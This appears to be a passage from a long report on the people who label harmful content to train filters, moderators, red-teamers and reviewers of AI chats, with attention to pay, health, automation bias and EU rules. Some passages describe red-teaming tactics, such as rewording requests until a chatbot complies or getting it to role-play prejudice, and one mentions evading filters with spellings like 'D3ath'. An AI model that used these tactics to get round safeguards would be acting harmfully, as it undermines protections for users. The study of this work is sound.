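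No published study appears to have counted abuse per agent before and after a company introduced a chatbot. Wang and colleagues measured complaints, and the South Korean survey relied on respondents' memory. Alibaba came closest to having the necessary data. It had assigned the AI to agents at random and had transcripts of 680,676 chats, as well as records from two weeks before the change. The researchers used a language model to rate how agents wrote after taking over from the AI. They could have used the same method to count customers' insults and threats per hour worked in both groups, and a short questionnaire to ask the agents how they felt.

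## The workers who label harmful material to train the filters

Before software can filter hostile messages, people usually have to read and label examples, and they are often paid much less than the moderators the filter will help. Some critics conclude that filters only move the harm from one workforce to another. Whether that is true depends on how many examples a filter needs, how long the labels stay useful and how many people share the reading.

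### How OpenAI built its text filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made a filter for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The researchers first wrote definitions for the annotators, with several levels of severity. For instance, calling an ethnic group dishonest counts as less severe than calling for its members to be killed.

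OpenAI then had to find examples, which is difficult because the worst material is rare. Only 0.017% of the user prompts it sampled contained hateful threats, so annotators reading prompts at random would have to get through almost six million to find 1,000. OpenAI instead used a method called active learning. It scored a large random batch with an early version of the filter, then sent annotators a mixture of random items, high-scoring items and items with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

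In one test, the filter scored 500,000 items and the researchers chose about 2,000 of them for labelling, then repeated the process twice. About 40% of the items chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random. To collect 1,000 harmful examples, annotators would need to read about 2,500 items instead of 29,000. This is far less work, but each hour is more unpleasant, because an annotator who labels 200 items a shift would read about 80 harmful ones instead of seven.

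Public datasets had few examples of self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so the researchers used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write some for the early version of the filter. One template was for a forum post about cutting, narrated by a teenage girl. The researchers also used these texts to train the annotators, who later labelled more machine-written examples of the rarest categories. Nobody seems to have studied whether such stories are easier to read because the people in them are invented.

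OpenAI's auditors check the annotators' work. For each of the eight categories, they review ten items that annotators labelled as harmful and ten that the filter rates as more likely harmful than not. They don't choose items at random because nearly all would be harmless, and annotators would look accurate even if they missed most of the harmful ones. The auditors therefore see mostly unpleasant material, though their samples are small.

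To find wrong labels, the researchers split the training data in half, train a model on each half and use it to score the other half. Auditors check a sample of the items where the model's result differs from the label. If more than 30% of the labels in that sample are wrong, annotators reread and relabel every item where the two differ.

Nobody has to read anything while the model trains, but testing it requires labelled examples that were not used in training, about 5,500 in OpenAI's experiment. Staff also deliberately try to make the trained filter fail. One early version classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and users can get around a filter with spellings such as "D3ath". The researchers then add examples that correct these faults and repeat the process.

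The choice of annotators affects what the filter learns. Markov and colleagues cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech, and they warn that majority votes can override minority views. A company could hire more annotators from the groups that hate speech targets. The filter would probably improve, but those annotators would spend their shifts reading attacks on people like themselves.

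### Moderators' decisions as training data

Platforms can also get labels without hiring annotators. When a moderator removes a post for hate speech, the decision becomes a labelled example. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the misinformation centre at Australia's RMIT University, notes that AI models learn from moderators' decisions as well as annotators'. Horacio Espinosa, a social scientist who moderated for a Meta subcontractor for five years, writes in *Working for the Machine* (2026) that "what we do is label" and argues that this describes the job better than "protecting communities" does.

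Reusing moderators' ordinary decisions as labels adds no exposure, since moderators have to view the posts anyway, so these decisions are the least harmful source of labels. But moderators decide in seconds, under rules that change, so the labels contain mistakes. A platform that wants better labels may ask for more detail or send the same post to several people, as the TikTok moderator Kevin described, but this increases exposure.

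Espinosa also says that the moderators who performed best got queues of increasingly violent and degrading material, including suicides and abused children. Accurate work therefore leads to more distressing work, although an employer might defend this on the grounds that mistakes on such posts matter most.

Moderators do not always know that they are training software. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), a Swiss report, says that moderators had to view the worst of social media for years and nobody told them why. According to El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026), their employer in Barcelona had assured them they were tracking fake news. The two articles appeared within a week of each other and seem to tell the same story, so they are not independent evidence. Moderators who knew they were training their replacement could ask for more money or look for another job,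 though they would still have to watch the same videos.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-documented case of filter training took place in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

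OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. The company used the labels to build a detector that later became part of ChatGPT. The detector could also remove toxic text from the data used to train future models.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, torture or murder in graphic detail. About three dozen workers were split into three teams by subject, so those on the sexual abuse team presumably read about little else.

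One worker had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. "That was torture," he told TIME. By Friday, he said, he was disturbed from "thinking through that picture". His account suggests that detailed text can cause intrusive images much as video can. But the texts he read were long narratives, and a one-line insult gives the reader much less to picture.

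Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. A worker would have just over two minutes for each passage at 250 per shift, and almost eight minutes at 70.

A rough calculation from the contract figures doesn't settle the dispute over labelling rates. OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour and put the contracts' final value at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours. At the labelling rate Sama gave, workers would label about 93,000 passages in that time, which fits TIME's "tens of thousands". At the rate the workers gave, they would label 200,000 to 333,000, which also fits if about three people read each passage.

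### Pay, counselling and the end of the contract

TIME reported that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs were near the top of it. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times the take-home pay TIME reported. Sama said this rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, which explains some of the gap.

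The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without a penalty. But a worker who moved to milder material would presumably have lost the bonus, which was 29% of their pay before commission.

All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and were rare because of pressure to be productive. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that individual and group sessions were available with licensed therapists, and that workers could reach the therapists at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

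In February 2022 Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. According to a billing document, it delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, including some in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of that kind, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened them. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

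Sama says it wound down its work for OpenAI because of the images. Employees said their managers attributed the decision to a TIME article, published on February 14, about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have played a part.

Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. Managers told them that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again. One worker recalled that the workers replied, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Ending the contract protected them from the material, but Sama does not seem to have offered them the same pay for safer work.

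### What former Sama workers said later

In July 2023 four former workers, including Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). Okinyi said he read up to 700 passages a day, many about sexual violence, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He began to avoid people and imagine sinister stories about those around him. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and left him.

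In a nine-hour shift, 700 passages would leave 46 seconds for each. That is enough time for passages of about 100 words but not for long ones, so the figure probably describes his busiest days.

The petition says that the workers developed PTSD, paranoia, depression and other illnesses, and that they never had psychosocial support. The second claim conflicts with the accounts of other workers, who told TIME that they had some counselling but had a low opinion of it. Jerz, in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, quotes a more cautious version of the claim, that support was absent or inadequate. The same passage puts the team at 51, compared with TIME's three dozen.

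OpenAI acknowledged to ITWeb Africa that this was "challenging work" and said that annotation should be done "humanely and willingly". It did not respond to the specific claims about illness, according to the site's article *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. OpenAI told the news site TheWrap that it had chosen Sama partly for Sama's commitment to good practices and had believed there would be a limit on workers' exposure to explicit content. Mathenge told TheWrap that he had not been able to weigh the job's risks because he needed work during the pandemic.

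Markov and colleagues give similar assurances in OpenAI's paper, writing that counsellors vet annotators before they opt in, and that annotators learn about the risks beforehand and can leave at any time. The petitioners say nobody warned them adequately about how brutal the texts would be. Both statements could be true, because the paper may describe different annotators. It came out six months after Sama withdrew, and OpenAI does not disclose which firms it uses.

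CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* reports later interviews with people who worked for Sama. Naftali Wambalo, a mathematics graduate, trained AI to recognise pornography, hate speech and excessive violence on social media. He said that watching so much pornography at work has made him hate sex and has damaged his marriage. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan thought she was taking a translation job but ended up reviewing footage of dismembered bodies.

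The workers also told CBS that Sama pushed them to finish faster than its clients required, which Sama denies. If they completed a six-month contract in three months, they could lose the other three months' pay, despite having read the same amount of disturbing material.

Nobody appears to have assessed the OpenAI team before and after the project, so the project's effect on their health is unknown. The accounts above come from at most eight of its 36 to 51 workers, and those who suffered most may have been the most willing to speak. But the accounts are consistent with each other and with the material they describe. Even the companies' replies are mostly about what support was available rather than whether the work was distressing.

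### Does labelling only move the harm?

Moderators have to judge hostile posts one at a time, but an annotator's decision on a single post can help a filter judge millions of later ones. Labelling can therefore reduce the total amount of hostile material that people read. The reduction depends on how many posts annotators have to label and how many the filter spares moderators from reading.

Suppose a platform has 200 moderators who each read 50 hostile items a day, or 10,000 a day together. To train a filter, it pays an outsourcing firm for 200,000 labels. Forty annotators each label 200 items a day for 25 days. Because the platform uses active learning, 40% of the items are hostile, so each annotator reads 80 hostile items a day and the team reads 80,000 over the 25 days. Once trained, the filter removes 60% of hostile items before a moderator sees them.

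This spares the moderators 6,000 hostile items a day. After 14 working days, they have avoided more hostile items than the annotators read.

The filter also needs new labels as language changes. Suppose the firm keeps four of the annotators to label another 20,000 items a month, and the same share of these is hostile. The table covers the filter's first year, with 300 working days, and assumes no moderators lose their jobs.

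| Group | People | Hostile items per person per day | Hostile items in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators without the filter | 200 | 50 | 3,000,000 |
| Moderators with the filter | 200 | 20 | 1,200,000 |
| Annotators, first set of labels | 40 | 80, for 25 days | 80,000 |
| Annotators, monthly relabelling | 4 | 80 | 96,000 |

Total exposure falls by 54%. The annotators read 176,000 hostile items and the moderators avoid 1.8 million, so about a tenth of the reading shifts to annotators and nobody has to do the rest. Even if three annotators read every item, their combined reading would be less than a third of what the moderators avoid.

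But the four permanent annotators now read 60% more hostile material each day than any moderator did before. If they work in Nairobi and the moderators work in Dublin, the filter has helped 200 better-paid people by burdening four worse-paid ones. If the platform cuts its moderators from 200 to 80, those who remain will still see 50 hostile items a day, and the employer will keep the savings.

Relabelling makes little difference here because the platform is large. A filter for a small platform or a minority language might spare moderators only 50 hostile items a day, or 1,250 a month. Relabelling on the same scale would expose annotators to 8,000 a month, so the filter would cause more exposure each month than it prevented. A small platform can avoid this by using a filter that others have already paid to train. There may be no such filter for a minority language, and only about 5% of the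 training examples for OpenAI's filter were in a language other than English.

The count also leaves out severity. If annotators read detailed accounts of child abuse so that moderators see fewer insults, one reading by an annotator may do more harm than the ten readings by moderators that it prevents.

OpenAI's project differs from this example because the detector mainly protected ChatGPT's users, not moderators. ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its launch. If one in 100 had received a single disturbing answer without the detector, 10,000 people would have had a brief unpleasant experience. Instead, a few dozen people in Nairobi read such material for months. Total exposure probably fell, but it became far more concentrated, and most of those who benefited never knew the annotators existed.

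Filters therefore reduce total exposure on large platforms, contrary to the claim that they merely move harm. A stronger criticism is that companies decide who bears the remaining exposure largely on the basis of cost. They could rotate the labelling among more people, pay enough for annotators to work shorter hours on it, and pay for treatment after the contract ends. In the example, 16 people who each spent a quarter of their time on relabelling would read an average of 20 hostile items a day, the same as the moderators.

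### Annotators' pay and health since 2025

Most recent research groups annotators with moderators or looks at annotators who label harmless data, like the comparison group in Gauthier and colleagues' study. Neither approach can show how people fare when they label abuse all day.

Equidem interviewed both moderators and annotators. Its report describes PTSD, dependence on drugs or alcohol, exploitative contracts and union-busting, but interviews cannot establish how common each is among annotators.

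Workers' organisations have published more personal accounts. Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, used to label pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then worked a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and PTSD and lost interest in sex, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. The labelling lasted eight months, according to the version on Green Social Thought. His labels seem to have been search tags meant to help people find pornography, not to block it, so work that protects nobody can involve the same exposure.

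404 Media reports that workers like Asia often earn a few dollars a day. Sama's workers on the OpenAI project earned roughly $12 to $18 for a nine-hour shift, so some annotators now appear to earn less than the people in TIME's investigation. But 404 Media's figure does not come from a survey, and it covers people who work online by the task, whose hours vary.

Such workers may also go unpaid. Remotasks was an online marketplace run by Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data. Ephantus Kanyugi told CBS News that Remotasks closed workers' accounts just before payday and accused them of breaking a policy. The company said it paid for all work that followed its guidelines. After workers complained publicly, Remotasks shut down in Kenya and locked everyone out.

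Automated scoring also affects pay. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, a Kenyan moderator called Aman says that the system's failures lowered reviewers' ratings and bonuses. According to the article, the scoring treats every decision as equally difficult. If annotators' pay depends on a similar score, those who get the ambiguous items will lose money, even though these are the items where human judgment is most useful to a filter.

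A useful survey would compare people who label threats and abuse with people at the same firm who label ordinary images, since both groups would have similar pay, managers and contracts. Sama would have been a suitable firm to survey in 2022, when it employed both groups.

### Meta's contract with Sama

Sama stopped moderating content and labelling text in early 2023 and concentrated on images and video. On April 16, 2026, it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi because Meta was ending its contract. Talks to save the jobs had failed, according to *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (Kimani, 2026). *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026) reports that the workers got six days' notice.

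Not all of the workers Sama was laying off worked for Meta. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* says most did, while the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish quotes Sama's phrase "a significant number". It is also unclear how much harmful material they saw. A month earlier, Swedish journalists had reported that Sama's annotators were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people in the bathroom or having sex. Neither Sama nor Meta has said whether this was the work that ended.

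The end of the contract may have reduced workers' exposure to strangers' private lives, but many people lost their income. The footage may also have gone to another contractor. The layoffs are poor evidence that AI has replaced annotators, since Sama blamed the lost contract, not automation.

Annotators in richer countries are losing jobs too. The RMIT newsletter reports that 720 jobs were at risk at a Dublin contractor that moderates content and trains AI. Meanwhile, spending on data labelling is growing. AFP cites a forecast that the market will grow from $3.8 billion in 2024 to more than $17 billion within five years.

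Companies increasingly want specialist annotators, so their spending on annotation can rise even as basic annotators lose work. RMIT cites *The Economist* as saying that advertisements for annotators with a PhD are now fairly common. Most of these specialists probably correct a model's answers in science or law and read little abuse. Better pay for specialists will not help former Sama workers unless they can get these jobs.

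### When AI models write the labels

Language models can now produce many of the labels that crowd workers used to provide. In August 2025 Google described a method in which people label only the cases that are hard for a model to classify. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025) explains the method in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labels a large collection of examples. Software then groups similar examples and looks for places where those labelled harmful overlap with those labelled harmless. Human experts label examples from these overlaps, the model trains on their answers, and the process repeats.

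After five or six rounds, 250 to 450 expert labels had replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The 10,000 in the title refers to the reduction in Google's production systems. The larger of the two models tested agreed with the experts 55% to 65% more when trained on the expert labels than when trained on the crowd's.

The method should also reduce exposure, though by less than the number of labels suggests. If only 1% of the crowd's 100,000 examples were harmful, the crowd read 1,000 harmful ones. Exposure would then fall by more than half even if all 450 of the experts' examples were harmful, and by much more if the crowd's data had a higher harmful share. The experts would mostly see borderline cases, which are harder to judge but often less graphic.

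Newer systems may also need less relabelling. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that looks up relevant examples when it judges an advertisement. When a new kind of violation appears, staff can add examples for the model to consult instead of collecting enough to retrain it, which lets Google start enforcing within days. In the invented example above, this could make most of the four annotators' monthly work unnecessary.

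Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who has interviewed online workers from 30 countries, told AFP that generative AI will need human-verified data for as long as it relies on automated learning. He may be right that some human-verified data will always be necessary, but Google's results suggest that hundreds of items could be enough, instead of hundreds of thousands. In 2022, Markov and colleagues found that adding large amounts of unchecked machine-written examples made their filter worse. They used GPT-3, though, and current models write and label text far better.

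People are hardest to replace in testing the filters. If the same AI model labels both the training examples and the test examples, a filter that copies its mistakes will get a perfect score, so people have to read a fresh sample of real messages and judge them independently. A platform needs such a sample for every language it covers and has to replace it as slang changes. Since automated moderation is often weaker in languages other than English, speakers of Amharic or Tigrinya, for example, may still be labelling threats after English-speaking annotators have mostly stopped.

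## People who test and oversee AI systems

As software takes over the first review, more of the human work is deciding the cases it cannot settle and checking its decisions. Other people test AI models for faults before public release. They often read fewer items than a moderator with a daily quota, but each item can take longer and a mistake can matter more.

Red-teamers get a model to produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault. They write a request, read the answer, judge how harmful it is, record how they got it and start again.

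Other staff read what real users have typed. At OpenAI, software flags suspicious ChatGPT conversations, and trained reviewers then examine the exchange, the rest of the conversation and the user's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules, which can lead to a ban. These reviewers may follow someone's private thoughts at length, whereas a social media moderator usually sees one post by a stranger. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. The article describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

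Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts to improve its models. Some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information, so distressing messages may reach people whose job is to rate the chatbot's answers rather than to help the user.

If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates it further, with advice from mental health experts on difficult cases. The company notifies the police when it considers the risk to other people imminent and credible, even if the user has not named a target or a time. OpenAI says it made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so the figure does not show how many frightening conversations staff investigated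 but did not report. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

Appeals staff confirm or reverse decisions that users contest. Meta plans to keep people making some of these decisions, and the EU's Digital Services Act bars most online platforms from settling complaints by software alone.

Auditors see mostly hostile posts when they check the software's removals and mostly harmless ones when they check its approvals. At the 97.6% accuracy TikTok reported for its automated moderation in the EU, an auditor who checked 500 decisions would find about 12 mistakes.

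### Writing harmful requests as well as reading the answers

Red-teamers have to invent abuse before they read any, which takes what *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls an "antagonistic imagination". For example, to test whether a model will help a racist, a red-teamer may have to learn how racists talk, write as one and keep rewording the request until the model complies.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teamers face risks that moderators, who see what other people have made, do not. Red-teamers help make the material and may feel guilty about it. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting guilt and shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

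The paper draws its evidence from activities other than testing and overseeing AI systems. American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence the veterans had seen. Some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas. In a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The stress was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, the version most like talking to a chatbot.

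These comparisons make harm plausible but do not show how common it is. Killing a person is very different from typing a request that will help make a model safer. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. The paper reports no illness rates of its own.

Its advice comes from the same professions. Actors use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and talk to each other about how a part made them feel. Red-teamers who work from home could use a separate account or chat program for their hostile persona and close it at the end of a session. Managers could also vary the subjects each person tests. Another suggestion is to imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen, but this did not protect people in a later experiment by McDonough and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested the other techniques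 on red-teamers.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how people felt before and after red-teaming. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on. For 45 minutes the participants tried to make chatbots express this prejudice, for instance by telling ChatGPT to play an interviewer who belittles a job applicant with a regional accent. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

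Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply. They also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, though their opinion of themselves did not clearly change. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. However, 14 said the session was too short, and some felt empowered by protecting people like themselves.

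The study had no control group, such as one that only read the same conversations, so it cannot separate the effect of writing the requests from that of reading the answers. The researchers measured feelings only just after the task, so the results provide little evidence about lasting harm. They had also turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, and a company that did no such screening might see worse reactions.

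Software can now write many of the hostile requests, but somebody may still have to read what the model produced. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that reviewers of automated red-teaming face exposure similar to that of people who do it by hand. Its authors read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they examined the results.

### The AURA study of content workers

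Most of the other evidence about red-teamers comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI models, and interviewed 22. They then discussed their findings and recommendations with 14 workers in two workshops. Only nine of the people surveyed did any red-teaming, and five of those nine also moderated content, labelled data or did both.

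Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content, while 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours. But the interviews suggest the work can be hard on people even at shorter hours. One worker had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" and bring the language back to the team. The researchers found that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output. Another worker liked using a prepared list of requests because it was reassuring not to have written them. This suggests that writing the requests is itself a burden, which a company can reduce by providing them.

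Across all three jobs, people who spent more hours a week with the content tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who spent more hours at a stretch (0.43). These correlations account for about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep quality. The survey cannot show the direction of causation. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

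Everyone surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to join, and another said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning contractors. Moral injury was among the problems that workshop participants were least inclined to recognise. Only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops provide only weak evidence about red-teamers.

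Zhang and colleagues recommend telling recruits what they will see, letting workers adjust their tools, offering several kinds of support, and creating a career path. They found participants partly through technology companies and contractors, which may have left out the least happy workers.

Rates of illness among red-teamers and conversation reviewers are still largely unmeasured. Gauthier and colleagues say that risks like those they found in moderators are emerging in red-teaming, but they did not study red-teamers. A sample of nine is far too small to estimate these rates. Even if none of the nine had been ill, the true rate could have been as high as a third.

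More senior staff have different problems. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 people who work in trust and safety, the departments that deal with harmful content and behaviour. Most were or had been managers or directors. They complained that they had responsibility but little control, and that colleagues and outsiders misunderstood the job. Almost three quarters had at least ten years' experience and nearly all still worked in technology, so the study provides little evidence about people who gave up early.

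People who test AI may also be afraid of what it could do. Several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, have taken leave because of mental strain, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). The article links the strain to studying the dangers of AI, so filtering hostile text would not relieve it.

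### Fatigue, numbing and turnover

Researchers have rarely tested whether exhausted moderators miss more threats, though it seems likely. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues only simulated fatigue for their deferral system. TaskUs's moderators reported that rushing lowered their accuracy scores. The AURA study links poor sleep to long exposure, but it did not check whether the people who slept badly made worse decisions.

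However, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found in a large dataset that people who did small online tasks for long periods kept up the same quality of work. But these workers could stop or switch tasks whenever they felt tired or bored, which moderators with a quota often cannot do. The result may therefore be better evidence of the value of being able to stop than of how long a moderator can concentrate.

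Numbing is harder to assess because it also protects people. One worker in the AURA study said becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud [their] judgment". In laboratory experiments, people judge a wrongdoing less harshly after reading about it several times. A moderator who sees the same insult 50 times a day might similarly start to let it through.

Barr reports that ordinary social media users who saw hateful content more often were more likely to step in, for example by replying to it, which suggests that they had become more sensitive. They seemed to grow numb only to content that was merely rude. If moderators react in the same way, they may become lenient about insults while staying alert to threats. This is only a guess, because moderators must judge every item, while users choose when to respond.

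Shulruff and Menking argue that emotion is part of the expertise in this work. Staff who stay curious about a case and can see it from several sides may notice things that a detached colleague would miss. The study did not compare the accuracy of engaged and detached staff, but if the argument is right, coping by switching off one's feelings is bad for users as well.

The effect of turnover on accuracy is also inferred, as nobody appears to have measured how many more mistakes a review team makes after losing experienced staff. When experienced reviewers leave, the team loses their knowledge of coded language and earlier cases, which replacements need time to learn. A new reviewer may mistake a threat for a joke if they have never seen a similar message turn out to be serious.

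### When reviewers stop checking the software

There is better evidence on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. It can affect rested, healthy reviewers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength varies with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the result. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithms' suggestions.

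Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the law that each illegal post broke. One group of 150 got a single suggestion from an AI assistant with a short reason. Another 150 got arguments from the assistant for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. The rest had no help. The researchers made the assistant right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

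| Type of AI help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% | 3 min 24 s |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 3 min 56 s |

People were most easily misled when the AI suggested a wrong law that closely resembled the right one. The arguments prevented many of these mistakes, even though the researchers had made the case for the wrong law look stronger than the others.

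If the table's figures are right, the single suggestion gives better overall results only when the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. *Careful Judge* (2026) tested eight hate speech detectors, which were wrong on 14.5% to 44.7% of items. Newer models are probably more accurate, and deciding whether a post is hateful is a different task from choosing a law. Still, a platform should know its software's error rate before showing moderators its verdicts. People also took about 16% longer with the arguments, and moderators on a fixed quota would have to take that time from breaks or other decisions.

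Reviewers also check less when disagreeing takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

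People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while the chance of a bonus made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling or digit errors but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. Judging the posts that software leaves to moderators is more like catching the second kind of error. A review tool that asks for a written reason only when a moderator overrules the software may discourage corrections in the same way, though the experiment did not involve hostile content.

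Moderators may do better than the people in these experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Crowd workers with nothing at stake may accept a suggestion to finish sooner. But moderators who have 15 seconds per video have a similar reason to accept it, even if they are experts.

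A company can test for automation bias by hiding the software's verdict for a random share of items and comparing reviewers' decisions with and without it. Hiding the verdict from auditors until they have given their own would stop them from copying it. None of these experiments measured reviewers' health, so it is unknown whether tired or distressed people defer to software more.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

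Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and overrule or stop the systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

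Neither article limits the overseer's workload or protects the overseer's health. Article 14 mentions health only as something that oversight should protect from the AI system. "Necessary support" could include counselling or enough time for each decision, but the Act does not specify either. An employer might therefore claim to comply while giving a well-trained overseer hundreds of cases a day, although a regulator could reply that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed.

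Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It will probably not cover most content moderation, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a system that scores moderators may need human oversight even if the system that triages their messages does not.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

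### Replacing the remaining reviewers with AI

The argument for replacing reviewers with models is that people cannot be harmed by a conversation about torture if they never see it, and a model, as far as anyone knows, is not distressed by reading it. Models also do not get tired during a shift. If Meta's figures are right, its models already make fewer mistakes on average than its reviewers, so keeping people in the job could harm them without helping users.

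Critics reply that people understand things that software misses. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance. Tonneau and colleagues found that their classifiers could not cleanly separate hate speech from other tweets. They also simulated a system that chose which tweets people should review. In the simulation, preventing most users' engagement with hateful tweets took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. Better models should reduce the number of moderators needed.

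*Careful Judge* gives a rough idea of how much reading a careful system would leave for people. Its method aims to keep errors at 5% by sending doubtful items to a person. It sent people between 15.6% and 30.2% of items, depending on the detector, compared with 35.7% to 70.6% under a simpler method.

The other objection is that a company needs human decisions to check whether its AI is right, just as it does when it tests a filter. Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes, for example, depends on someone deciding what counts as a mistake. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has had trouble ensuring that people do such work themselves, and that several of its contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

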